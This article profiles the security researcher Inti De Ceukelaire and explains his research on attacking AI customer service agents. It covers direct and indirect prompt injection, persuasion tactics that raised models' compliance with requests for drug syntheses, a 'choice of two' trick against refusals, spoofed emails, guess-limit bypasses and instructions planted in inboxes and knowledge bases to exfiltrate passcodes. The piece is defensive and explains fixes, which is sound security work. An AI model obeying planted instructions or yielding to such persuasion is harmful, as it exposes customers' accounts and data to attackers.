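# Inti De Ceukelaire on security flaws in chatbots and applications built on language models

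## Who is Inti De Ceukelaire, and how did he hack before chatbots?

Inti De Ceukelaire (born 1995 in Aalst, Belgium) is a hacker who looks for security flaws in companies' software and reports them, usually for a reward. He is a founding member of Intigriti, a European platform that connects companies with hackers like him. Since 2023 he has argued in interviews and talks that AI systems are easy to manipulate, and in August 2026 he presented flaws in AI customer service agents at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. His public record on AI consists of only a few interviews, a lecture he has given in several places and one detailed technical talk. That talk draws heavily on methods he had used against helpdesks and email systems for years.

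### A shop's support bot

An online shoe shop with a chat window for customers illustrates most of the vocabulary. The chat uses a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that replies to text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. An LLM on its own can chat about shoes, but it has no access to this shop's rules on returns. So the shop adds a knowledge base, the collection of company documents and pages that a support bot searches for its answers. When a customer asks how long she has to return a pair of boots, the software finds the passage on returns and gives it to the LLM along with her question, and the LLM uses both to write a reply.

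If the shop now links the bot to its order system, the bot becomes an AI agent, which is an LLM connected to software so that it can look up data or take actions as well as answer. When the customer wants her money back, the agent makes a tool call, which is a request to another system, in this case to refund a certain order. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), the written account of the DEF CON talk, gives other examples of what a support bot might be able to do, such as editing a customer's profile, reading out billing statements or moving money to another account.

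Before it does any of this, the shop has to verify who is asking. It might send a one-time passcode to the customer's email or phone and ask her to repeat it. A less secure method is to check only the address or phone number the request seems to come from. Attackers get around this by spoofing, or making a message or call appear to come from someone else.

LLMs bring a further problem. The shop's instructions, the passages from the knowledge base and the customer's own words all reach the model as text, and the model has no dependable way to tell which of it to obey. Prompt injection exploits this by getting an LLM to follow instructions in text that it should have treated only as data or as an ordinary user's request. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat, for instance telling the bot to forget the thirty-day limit and refund a pair of boots from last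 year. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places them in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. For example, someone could end a product review with a line addressed to the bot, which would read it when another customer asked an ordinary question about those boots.

Indirect prompt injection became a public concern in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI began letting developers build ChatGPT into products that browse the web. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* described how Kai Greshake, a German security researcher, hid a prompt on his own web page that made Microsoft's Bing chatbot pose as a Microsoft employee offering discounts and try to obtain the visitor's credit card details. Simon Willison, a software developer who had studied the problem, told the magazine there were no good fixes.

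### Bug bounties and triage

De Ceukelaire started hacking at fourteen, after he asked for a Nintendo for Christmas and got a PlayStation Portable. He looked for a way to run Nintendo games on it and read in online guides that the first step was to make the device crash. He tried custom fonts, video previews and subtitles. In *Meet the Hacker*, a 2019 interview with Detectify, a company that sells security scanners, he recalled that he finally crashed it with a bookmark to a web page whose title consisted of a vast number of As. He had no idea why it worked, but he posted the crash log on a forum, where others told him that he had found a way to run his own code on the machine.

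He never studied computer science, and he thinks this helped. In SecurityWeek's profile of him, *Hacker Conversations*, he says he tested assumptions a trained engineer would have skipped, and knows some technical matters more deeply because he failed at them more often. At fifteen he reported a few bugs to Google, which fixed them in about a week. In 2023 he told the trade magazine Computable that Google paid him 1,200 dollars for another bug when he was sixteen, more than he had ever earned from his student job at a supermarket.

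The Google money came from a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders who find and report security flaws under agreed rules. Platforms such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti run these schemes for companies. Without agreed rules, a hacker who reports a flaw has often broken the law in finding it. De Ceukelaire has a criminal record for this because a large organisation took him to court over a report. The judge found him guilty but imposed no punishment.

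Each report then goes through triage, in which someone checks the flaw, ranks its severity, and accepts or rejects the report. On its page for a trade fair, *RSA Conference 2026* (2026), Intigriti tells clients that they pay only for valid vulnerabilities that its triage team has verified. Triagers want findings they can reproduce and reject reports that make claims without evidence, according to pwnii's *Write triager-grade Bug Bounty reports with Claude Code* (2026), written for the rival platform YesWeHack. Severity is more a matter of opinion. De Ceukelaire told Detectify that when one type of flaw was new, some companies paid 100 dollars for it and others 10,000. Facebook once dismissed one of his reports as a non-issue, then paid for it after he had published the finding with the company's permission and the press had picked it up. So a bounty is decent evidence that a flaw existed,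 but rather weak evidence of how severe it was.

De Ceukelaire joined Intigriti, a bug bounty platform, after reading in a newspaper that Stijn Jans, a man from his home town, had started it. He told Computable that the platform is not named after him, despite the similar name. Intigriti says it was founded in 2016. In 2019 he said he had been there for about a year, though he was already hunting bugs through the platform in 2017. In 2025, *‘Everyone should learn to hack’*, an interview in the British trade publication Computing, gave his title as Chief Hacker Officer, as did a speaker page from the security company Fortinet. By June 2026, his biography at SecAppDev (2026), a conference on secure software, called him a "Founding Member", as does the September 2026 article on customer service agents. The newer title does not mean that he founded the company, since Jans had already started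 it when he joined.

Bug bounties also shaped how De Ceukelaire works. He tries hardest to avoid "duplicates", which are reports of flaws that someone else has already reported. Hundreds of people may be running the same checks on the same website, and automated scanners run them even faster. He therefore leaves the common technical errors to others and looks for logic flaws, where every part of a system does what its maker intended but an attacker can still get in. He told Detectify that scanners miss these flaws because finding them requires understanding the application and the business behind it. He picks a feature that looks as if it must have a flaw, works out on paper what an attacker might want from it, and only then searches for the bug that would make the attack possible. He admits that he sometimes spends a long time on an idea and finds nothing.

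### Ticket Trick

The best-known result of this approach dates from 2017. De Ceukelaire was then working days at a Belgian radio station, in a job unrelated to security, and hacking for a few hours a week at most. Slack, the workplace chat service, interested him because companies keep sensitive information in it and sometimes let anyone with a company email address join. He told De Cremer (2017), in *Hello from the other side. Interview with a bug bounty hunter*, that he took a beer, lay down on the sofa and went through every way in he could think of.

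The method he found, which he named Ticket Trick, exploited companies' helpdesks. A chat service that admits anyone with an email address at the company's domain is secure only if outsiders can't read mail sent there. But many companies had support software that turned email sent to a company address into a ticket on a website, where a customer could read it. If the chat service sent its confirmation link to such an address, an outsider could read the link. De Ceukelaire used this to join the internal Slack of GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, and later that of the video site Vimeo, which paid him 2,000 dollars. The same flaw exposed other services, including Twitter, where some companies had opened their accounts with the support address, so a password reset email would also arrive as a ticket.

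Reports differ on how many companies he accessed. The Next Web's *This hacker gained access to hundreds of companies through their helpdesk* (2017) gives the number as hundreds in its title, while SecurityWeek's *Internal Communications of Many Firms Exposed by Helpdesk Flaws* says he got into dozens of organisations and that the flaw could affect hundreds. He found the same basic weakness in half of the support desk applications he examined, and earned more than 20,000 dollars in bounties before tax. He said he had seen no sign of anyone using the trick before him. Security professionals had been screening the affected websites for years, and as far as he knew none of them had noticed the flaw.

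When he reported the flaw, the companies responded differently. Slack's own software was sound. The Next Web's *Ethical hacker Inti de Ceukelaire on why he does what he does* (2017) noted that the leak lay in the integration with other software. Slack changed its emails anyway, so that an attacker could no longer predict the address they came from, and paid him a bounty. Microsoft, which owns the rival chat service Yammer, said the technique was not a security vulnerability. One maker of support software left the problem for its customers to deal with, although by his account it could easily have fixed it for many of them at once.

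### Read the Bleeping RFC

De Ceukelaire's next large subject was RFCs ("Requests for Comments"), the numbered documents that set out technical standards for the internet, such as the format of an email. He gave a talk about them, "Read the Bleeping RFC", at the hacker conference NahamCon in 2022, at Cybersec Europe in Brussels in April 2023, and at SecAppDev in June 2026.

Many of these standards are more than thirty years old, he told Computable ahead of the Brussels talk, and people now use them for purposes their designers never had in mind. A hole in a standard is also much harder to close than a hole in a product. A company can fix its own program by issuing a patch for customers to install, but a flawed standard is built into many programs by different makers, automatic tests for it are difficult to write, and changing it means altering the foundations of the internet. According to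 the abstract of the lecture, SecAppDev's *RTFR (Read The Bleeping RFC)* (2026), a program that follows the standard faithfully is sometimes more exposed than one that does not.

Email addresses show how that can happen. The standard allows a comment in brackets inside an address, which mail servers ignore and a developer who hasn't read the standard has no reason to expect. De Ceukelaire read it and saw that a comment could contain code, which a careless website might run when it displayed the address. The address would still be valid, so a form that checked only for validity would accept it.

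By 2023, most of De Ceukelaire's work was reading. He told Computable that while other hackers start typing at once, he often spends several hours reading a standard from beginning to end. He estimated that the hacking then takes about ten minutes. He seems to have developed this habit over time. In 2017 he told De Cremer that he was chaotic and followed his gut, although he already wanted to understand how a business worked before he touched its systems. In the 2025 interview with Computing, he called his more developed approach "context-aware hacking". He reads all of a company's documentation "over and over" until he understands the firm well enough to guess what mistakes its developers are likely to have made.

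### The dark side of responsibility

De Ceukelaire told Computable that his favourite method of attack is one he calls *de schaduwzijde van de verantwoordelijkheid* (the dark side of responsibility), a term he made up. A software supplier and a developer at the company that buys the software each assume that the other has done the security checks, and very often neither has. Joining two well-secured products can still create security flaws. He finds this at the technology giants too, sometimes more than at ordinary companies, because they consist of so many isolated groups that it is no longer clear who should check what.

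Ticket Trick fits the description closely. The chat service used the company's email domain to keep strangers out, but the helpdesk was there to take messages from strangers, and nobody was responsible for examining the two systems together. The Detectify interview includes a smaller, similar case. De Ceukelaire sent companies transfers of one cent each, with code in the description field, to see whether their financial software would run it. The code ran at the bank instead. His interviewer, a security researcher, had once managed something similar, and in that case the bank had treated the text as safe because it arrived through a partner company. De Ceukelaire's rule for such cases was that anything containing user input "should never be trusted".

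A support agent is hard to build on that rule because its whole job is to read what strangers write and respond to it. It also connects many systems. The shoe shop may rent its LLM from one company and its helpdesk software from another, and connect both to its own order system, and any of the three parties can assume that another is checking who the customer is. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire themselves link three of their attacks on AI agents to the older work. They compare one to Ticket Trick, take another from "Read the Bleeping RFC", and trace the third to two pieces of software that read the same email address differently, with neither technically wrong. The helpdesks of 2017 mostly just displayed incoming messages, whereas an agent with access to accounts and payments can carry out the instructions in them.

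## Why does he say that an AI system can be talked into things?

In February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, De Ceukelaire said in PYMNTS's *How Hackers Are Using AI to Evade Cybersecurity Defenses* that AI "can be easily fooled". He meant that AI made more programming mistakes, and introduced more security holes, than a normal person would, not that chatbots could be persuaded. He also doubted security products that use AI to recognise attacks by their patterns, because the patterns keep changing. His remark about code is now dated. By September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was offering business customers a tool that scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs, according to the *System Card* (2026) in which it reports its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. De Ceukelaire's argument that people can manipulate a model simply by talking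 to it comes from a lecture and an interview in 2025.

### Artifhacking Intelligence

He gave the lecture, "Artifhacking Intelligence", at Howest, a university college in Flanders, by May 2025 and at Hasselt University on 27 November. The detailed account of it is a blog post by one person in the Howest audience, *How Inti De Ceukelaire changed how I view AI* (2025), so the examples here rely on that person's memory.

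De Ceukelaire claimed that a few subtle nudges can make an AI system's answers predictable, and that people can be influenced in a similar way. To illustrate this, he opened a talk dressed as a Power Ranger while an instrumental version of Eiffel 65's "Blue" played in the dark. He then told the audience he had picked the song because more of them would say blue if he asked for their favourite colour at that moment.

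An LLM can be talked into things because it usually picks each next word with some randomness, according to probabilities that depend on all the text so far, including text unrelated to the question. When the blogger once filled a chat with texts about fruit and then asked the chatbot for its favourite food, it tended to name something healthy rather than fries. Such text makes an answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. That is often enough for an attacker, who can open a new chat and try again.

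De Ceukelaire then discussed how cameras can be tricked. He showed a stop sign with rectangular stickers on it. Any driver would still recognise it, but an AI system might mistake it for a different sign. He also explained how someone could trick a number-plate camera by wearing a shirt printed with number plates.

The last part was a game. After discussing how interrogators manipulate people into confessing, he presented a chatbot he had set up as a murder suspect and asked the audience to get a PIN, a password and a confession out of it. With some hints from him, they got the PIN and the password before time ran out. He told them they could have got the confession by posing as the suspect's lawyer and asking for information to build the defence. The game demonstrates the technique well, but De Ceukelaire had built the bot for people to break, so their success is little evidence of how well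 a company's bot would resist manipulation.

The Hasselt lecture was for the university's doctoral schools, though the invitation was also aimed at people in IT, HR, marketing and management. UHasselt's *Artifhacking Intelligence (PhD Reflect & Connect)* (2025) promised live demonstrations of "exactly how anyone can hack AI" and advice on detecting and defending against such tricks. Afterwards, the university wrote in *PhD Reflect and Connect* that the session had shown why researchers increasingly need to understand AI.

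### A choice of two

In the 2025 interview with Computing, De Ceukelaire said that a model that refuses a direct instruction will often comply if the user offers it a choice between two options. The journalist paraphrased this part and compared the technique to handling a determined toddler. De Ceukelaire said he had tried it on many LLMs and on "large action models", which turn a request into an action, and that it frequently worked, but he gave no figures.

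A customer of the shoe shop, for example, might tell the bot to refund last year's boots, and it would cite the thirty-day limit. She could then ask whether it would rather put the money back on her card or give her a voucher. She is now taking the refund for granted, and in ordinary writing people usually answer an either-or question with one of the two options. A model that predicts likely text could therefore tend to pick one. This is only a plausible explanation, though it would fit the lecture's argument.

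De Ceukelaire also asked whether it is "still hacking" if an ordinary customer can get a bot to refund an airline ticket or give away gift cards just by asking. He left the question open. His own record suggests that it is, since the main step in Ticket Trick was to sign up with an email address, which takes no code either. The two methods differ in how many people could use them. Lennart Meincke, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, similarly says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* that people may not need to be security experts to get models to misbehave.

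The definition of a security flaw matters to bug bounty hunters because a company may reject a report at triage if it regards a refund that someone talked a chatbot into giving as a customer service problem. De Ceukelaire told Computing that a request sent to a company's inbox can now delete the sender's profile, or "maybe somebody else's profile". Deleting somebody else's profile is a security flaw by any definition. Anthropic ran a week-long live bug bounty for prompt injection, a related kind of flaw, around the release of its model Claude Opus 4.8.

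### Stop signs and number plates

The lecture and the interview discuss altered pictures, persuasion and planted instructions together. These tricks exploit different weaknesses, and evidence about one doesn't apply to the others.

The stop sign example involves an altered picture. An image classifier uses the brightness and colour of each pixel to calculate a score for every label it knows, then picks the label with the highest score. In a talk for software developers, Mirko Ross described how an attacker can add a calculated pattern of noise to an image, so that many small numerical changes add up to a wrong label. Stickers can do the same to a real sign. This attack doesn't involve persuasion, and the classifier has no instructions to disobey. The example supports De Ceukelaire's broader point that AI systems can fail where a person wouldn't, but it isn't evidence that a chatbot will give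 refunds.

The blogger presents the two examples together, but the shirt works differently. The camera may read the plate correctly, and the mistake is to assume that anything that looks like a number plate must be on a car. This is closer to prompt injection, where a model also reads the text correctly but gives it authority it shouldn't have. The blogger noted that people check the data from such cameras for mistakes, but thought it wouldn't take long to find a system without those checks.

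### Experiments on persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much better. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven principles that persuade people also work on a language model. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, had identified these principles in earlier work. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, an anaesthetic. For each request and principle, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran each prompt 1,000 times, for 28,000 conversations in all, and had another LLM judge whether the model had complied.

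The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those with persuasion. It explained how to synthesize lidocaine 5% of the time when the user claimed that Jim Smith, a man with no knowledge of AI, had said it would help, and 95% of the time when the user attributed the claim to Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer. Making a small request first was even more effective. Meincke and colleagues found that the model called the user a jerk in 19% of conversations when asked directly, and in all of them when the user had first asked it to say "bozo".

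All seven control prompts for lidocaine asked for the same information and left out or neutralised the persuasion, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% depending on the rest of the wording. This variation supports De Ceukelaire's argument about nudges at least as well as the main result does. It also makes it hard to tell which persuasion principle works best, and the researchers warn against ranking them. In a small follow-up with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only half of the cases. In the others, the model already complied nearly always or hardly ever.

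A larger study replaced this one in May 2026. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which can all reason through a request before answering. Across 126,000 conversations, they asked the models how to synthesize six regulated substances. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, a gain of 16 percentage points, compared with about 40 in the first study. The table gives the results for each principle across all three models, with an example of how the researchers worded it.

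| Principle | Example | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The user first asks about an easier, related substance | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | "Your sister" asks, instead of an unknown woman | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Students commonly look for different approaches | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | Marie Curie asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | The system is about to restart | 54% | 63% |
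| Liking | The user praises the model's clear explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has copied out notes by hand for the model | 24% | 31% |

Some individual results were much larger. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested with an anabolic steroid, replacing an unknown woman with "your sister" raised compliance from 6% to 66%. Sometimes a model's reasoning included a remark that the user was trying to flatter it. Knowledge at Wharton noted that newer models appear harder to sway than older ones, but Meincke said he would be surprised if the problem ever disappeared completely.

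These studies support De Ceukelaire's general claim that ordinary conversational tactics can change what a model does, but it is less certain how far they apply to a shop's support bot. For the 2026 study, the researchers chose requests about substances that the models sometimes answered and sometimes refused, so the 16 points apply to borderline requests. All three models are also the smaller, cheaper ones in their makers' ranges. Safety training makes models cautious about drug recipes, but a refund is a normal thing to ask for. Whether last year's boots qualify for one depends on the shop's own rules, and the experiments didn't test how firmly a model sticks to those.

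Meincke and colleagues didn't test the choice between two options either. A similar technique, door-in-the-face, has a long record of working on people. Someone makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research that found weaker results with models, where strategies based on retreating to a smaller request ranked among the least effective. The opposite approach, starting with something innocent and working up, succeeded in 84% to 94% of attacks on average. So a bargaining trick that works on people won't necessarily work on a model, and the evidence for the two-options technique remains De Ceukelaire's own experience.

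### Planted instructions

A planted instruction only has to reach the model in a place where the model will follow it, so it doesn't have to be persuasive. Programmers solved a similar problem in database software by sending commands and users' data separately, but an LLM still receives both in the same stream of text. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in an essay quoted by Willison (2025), argue that each proposed repair creates a new way to attack. If developers put special markers around untrusted text, attackers include the markers in theirs, and if developers rank instructions by priority, attackers claim the highest priority.

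Laboratories have nevertheless made models much better at ignoring planted instructions, as Anthropic's tests over the past year show. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, but a single strong attack still worked 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

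An attack's success also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed every time in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

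Progress was uneven after that, and Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 before it added safeguards. Robustness clearly improved with Opus 5 in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model used a web browser. On a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. Gray Swan used a different test for Opus 4.5, so those figures aren't comparable. In September, Claude Mythos 5.1 became Anthropic's most robust model yet on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Later that month, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model, although Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

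Current models resist planted instructions better than earlier ones, in some settings by a wide margin. De Ceukelaire's statement that models are "still very prone to manipulation techniques" dates from 2025 and would be too sweeping to describe how the best models of late 2026 handle a hostile web page. But a 2.0% success rate is worth an attacker's time if he can try as often as he likes, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

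These tests also leave out much of what De Ceukelaire was describing. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text comes from a third party, so a model can learn to distrust instructions in a web page or an email, but a customer who lies in the chat is the person the bot is there to help. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 suggest that a model can get better at resisting indirect injection and worse at handling users' false claims. The model had a record score against indirect injection, but it accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The murder suspect's supposed lawyer made that kind of claim, as does anyone who tells a support bot that an account is theirs.

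## How did the AI customer service agents he tested fail?

A company can guard against false claims by having its software verify who the customer is before the agent acts on an account. De Ceukelaire's talk at DEF CON in August 2026 was largely about getting past those checks. Some of his methods involve persuading a model, but more often the agent acted on something other than what the software had verified.

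De Ceukelaire found that requiring a person to approve an AI agent's actions can fail because the person and the agent may not be looking at the same thing. He presented this in "Hacking Human-in-the-Loop Systems", one of four talks that Intigriti's team gave at DEF CON 34's Bug Bounty Village in August, according to Ayoub (2026) in *Bug Bytes #239*, the company's newsletter.

De Ceukelaire and Ayoub, who writes about security for Intigriti, published their written account of the talk on 2 September. They report that the research earned more than $50,000 in bounties in "just a few weekends", without automated scanners. They don't name the companies that paid or break the sum down by flaw. Some of their cases come from real systems, and others are illustrations with an invented company. They write little about fixes, but several of the flaws have fixes that are already in a published standard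 or are ordinary good practice in web security.

### Who sent the email?

An email has two sender addresses, which don't have to match. Mail servers use the "envelope" address to deliver the message, while the recipient sees the one in the From line. A common check called SPF covers only the envelope address, confirming that its domain permits the server to send its mail. An attacker can pass this check with a domain they own and put a customer's address in the From line. If the shoe shop's agent uses the From line to decide whose account to open, without comparing the two addresses, it will treat the attacker as the customer.

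In one real case, a company's chatbot could email a customer a transcript of the chat and let her continue the conversation by email, but it didn't properly check who sent those emails. De Ceukelaire could spoof the victim's address and add a simple prompt to make the chatbot send her a phishing email from the company's own support address. Most security teams would consider the transcript feature minor on its own. With some chatbots, an attacker could also get a copy of the reply meant for the victim, which is much worse if the agent can disclose her billing statements.

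The email standard DMARC adds the missing comparison. Under the version issued in May 2026 by the RFC Editor, which publishes internet standards, a message passes only if the verified domain matches the one in the From line. If a customer uses a Gmail address, a pass confirms that Google authorised the use of its domain, but not which customer sent the message, because DMARC doesn't check the part before the @ sign. DMARC also can't produce a result for a malformed message with more than one From line, and the standard lets the recipient decide what to do with one. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe messages that exploit such ambiguity so that the mail check and the agent identify different senders. An agent should refuse to act on a message unless it has exactly one author.

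Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe how an attacker could use an automatic reply from a customer's mailbox to give the agent instructions in her name. The email really does come from her mailbox, but she didn't write it. Such a reply lacks "authentication intent", a term from NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity. A login shows this intent if the person has to respond explicitly to each request, which makes it harder to use her credentials without her knowledge.

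The shop could let the agent answer anyone's questions about returns by email, but require customers to log in to the website before it discusses their orders or sends them money. Discarding every email that fails DMARC isn't a solution, because legitimate messages can fail after passing through a mailing list or forwarding address, and the standard tells recipients not to reject mail based on the sending domain's policy alone.

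### How many guesses does an attacker get?

Suppose the agent does ask for proof before changing the phone number on a customer's account, and emails the customer a one-time passcode. An attacker who can't read her email has to guess the code, and the agent stops him after a few wrong answers.

The agent that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire use to demonstrate this flaw counted wrong answers separately for each spelling of the email address. As De Ceukelaire had explained in "Read the Bleeping RFC", the address of one mailbox can have several valid spellings. The software that counted the guesses compared only the text of the addresses, so a new spelling gave him three more guesses at the same account.

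A six-digit code has a million possible values, so three guesses have a 0.0003% chance of success. If the attacker can reset the count 1,000 times while the code stays the same, he gets about 3,000 different guesses, and his chance rises to 0.3%. An attacker who doesn't care whose account he gets could try this on 1,000 accounts and expect to enter about three. If the shop counts wrong answers per account, new spellings don't give him more guesses, and his chance on each account stays at 0.0003%.

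Generating a new code for each attempt would barely change the attacker's odds, although Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that it makes the trick futile. Each guess would still have a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so 3,000 guesses succeed about 0.3% of the time either way, provided the attacker can keep resetting the count. New codes do help in another way, because thousands of unexpected emails would probably alert the victim.

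Under NIST's guidelines for US government services, a new code must not reset the count of failed attempts, and the service must disable that method of logging in to an account after at most 100 consecutive failures. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Each code works only once and expires within ten minutes, so an attacker would have to make five guesses a second to reach 3,000 in time, which is difficult when the bot takes several seconds to answer. NIST doesn't accept emailed codes for this kind of login, although it allows them for confirming an address or recovering an account.

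Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that an attacker could also get more guesses by phone. Many companies have an automated phone line alongside the chat, with its own checks. Some lines check only the caller's number, which an attacker can spoof. Others ask for a detail such as a booking reference or a postcode, or email a passcode for the caller to read back. Even if the chat counts wrong answers correctly, a caller may be able to hang up and start again.

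In one documented case, they took over an account by guessing the last four digits of the customer's US Social Security number. There are only 10,000 possibilities, and unlike a passcode, those digits don't expire. Without a limit on guesses, an attacker who tries every combination will find the right one, after 5,000 guesses on average. The fix is to limit the total number of wrong guesses per account across both chat and phone. NIST's guidelines rule out identifying customers by voice instead. An attacker can exploit a strict limit by deliberately guessing wrong to lock a customer out, so NIST permits extra measures to make such lockouts less likely.

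### What does the address mean to the database?

In the attacks on identity and verification, the attacker pretends to be someone else. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also describe an attack in which he logs in as himself and still gets another customer's data.

Like "Read the Bleeping RFC", this attack uses the fact that an email address can contain a comment, which mail software ignores. Messages sent to the address still reach the attacker's mailbox, so he can prove that the address is his. The agent then copies the whole address, including the comment, into its request to the company's customer database. The software that receives the request doesn't recognize comments in email addresses, and it treats certain punctuation marks as separators between pieces of information. It can therefore read part of the comment as a second address and look up the account that belongs to that address.

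The login step accepted the address because the mailbox was real, and the database accepted it because the request came from the company's own agent. Neither checked that the account being opened belonged to the person who had logged in. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report that the backend returned the victim's profile, but they use invented addresses and don't make clear whether this happened at a real company.

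The agent shouldn't choose the account from text. Once a customer has logged in, the shop's software can attach her internal account number to everything the agent requests, and the database can refuse to return any other account. Nothing she types would then change whose data the agent sees. Developers should also encode any text they put into such a request, so that the receiving software treats punctuation as part of the value. Web developers have done this for decades, but they can easily forget to when the text comes from an agent, because the request looks internal.

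A documented case involved a similar mistake with the offer number a customer could give the agent to ask about a discount. The backend treated the number as the location of a file, without checking that it was a number. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire confirmed this and describe how an attacker could make the agent fetch a file he had uploaded and read it as the shop's real offer. Because the file would arrive as the result of the agent's own tool call, nothing would mark it as untrusted. The shop can prevent this by accepting only offer numbers on its own list and keeping customers' uploads where the offer system can't reach them.

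### What else is in the support inbox?

Companies still use their support address to open accounts with other services, as some companies exposed to Ticket Trick did. An AI agent that reads the whole support inbox therefore reads password resets, verification codes and receipts as well as customers' questions.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire illustrate the danger with a hypothetical attack on an invented company's account on X, formerly Twitter. An attacker emails the agent a harmless-looking instruction about a message that will arrive later. When X sends a real passcode, the agent follows the instruction and sends the attacker the code. They don't claim to have taken over anyone's X account. The attack works only if the agent remembers instructions from one email to the next, which they say many customer service agents do, and can send information to an outside address.

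The attacker in this example didn't have to defeat X's security. X sent its code to the right inbox, assuming that only trusted people could read it, and the shop gave an agent access to that inbox without considering what else arrived there. Nothing checked who was entitled to give the agent instructions. Verifying the sender would stop an attacker who poses as X, but not one who writes from his own address, so the shop also has to limit what the agent can read and do. It can use a separate email address, which the agent can't access, for its own accounts. It can also stop the agent from carrying instructions over from one sender's email to another's, and from contacting web addresses that aren't on an approved list.

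Other customers' conversations need the same protection. Support systems often give each case an email address with a predictable number, so an outsider can guess the address of another customer's case and email instructions to it. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe how those instructions could lead an agent to summarise the case and send the summary out. Random case numbers would make the addresses hard to guess, and the system could accept mail only from people already in the conversation.

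Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found a related attack that doesn't need access to a support inbox. Text hidden in an email could influence the AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser when the recipient used it to write a reply. The reply could then carry a code from the email to the attacker. They reported this to Chrome's vulnerability programme, where the report was eventually marked "Won't Fix".

They don't give Google's reason. The report seems to concern something Google takes seriously. Google called indirect prompt injection the main new threat to browsers with AI agents in a post on its security blog. It asks people to report hidden instructions on web pages that make Chrome's AI reveal information it shouldn't, according to Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome*, and TechRepublic's *Google Chrome’s New AI Security Aims to Stop Hackers Cold* (2025) reported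 a $20,000 bounty for breaking through the new protections. Google may have thought the attack depended too much on the user, who has to ask for the reply, but this is a guess. The status means only that Google didn't plan a fix in response to this report. It doesn't show whether the attack worked or how much harm it could do.

### Who wrote the knowledge base?

The shop's agent gets its facts from the knowledge base, which may be filled by a crawler, a program that collects pages from the company's website. Many such sites also contain text written by customers, such as forum comments and profiles. If the crawler stores everything from the company's domain in the same way, the knowledge base doesn't distinguish a stranger's comment from the official returns policy.

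In one of Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's examples, someone mentions a nonexistent discount code in a comment on a company's forum. A crawler adds the comment to the AI agent's knowledge base, and when a customer later asks about discounts, the agent offers her the code. The staff who supervise the agent see a citation that looks like any other company document. The fake code only annoys the customer at checkout, but a false phone number for the fraud department could get into the knowledge base the same way and would do far more harm.

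Instructions planted in user profiles can be more persistent. Crawlers routinely visit certain standard addresses on a website, and some sites let users choose names that place their profiles at one of those addresses. The crawler then collects the profile on every visit, along with any instructions the user has written there for the agent. Those instructions could stay inactive until a customer used a particular phrase. The profile might also direct a poorly secured crawler to addresses inside the company's network.

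The crawler relied on the domain name to judge who had written a page, and the agent relied on the crawler. The shop can fix this by indexing only a list of pages that its staff maintain. If it also wants the agent to use forum posts, for example because customers often know which boots run small, it should store them separately and have the agent present them as customers' opinions. The software can check a discount code against the order system before the agent mentions it. Websites should also reserve the standard addresses so that no user can register them.

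### Which of the flaws need an LLM?

Most of these flaws could exist without an LLM. A simple program that changed a delivery address whenever an email appeared to come from the right sender would be open to spoofing, and a login form can miscount guesses. The table compares each flaw's possible effects in older software with what changes once a company connects an agent.

| Flaw | Without an LLM | With an AI agent |
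|---|---|---|
| Identity | Any program that acts on emails can accept a false sender | The attacker can ask in plain words for anything the agent's tools allow |
| Verification | A website or phone line can miscount guesses | A correct guess gives access to whatever the agent can change |
| Parsing | Two programs can read the same text differently | The agent carries text from a stranger into internal systems |
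| Inbox access | A helpdesk can display private mail to an outsider | The agent can follow an instruction to find a code and send it out |
| Knowledge base | A site's search can return a false comment | The agent can repeat the comment as company policy or obey instructions in it |

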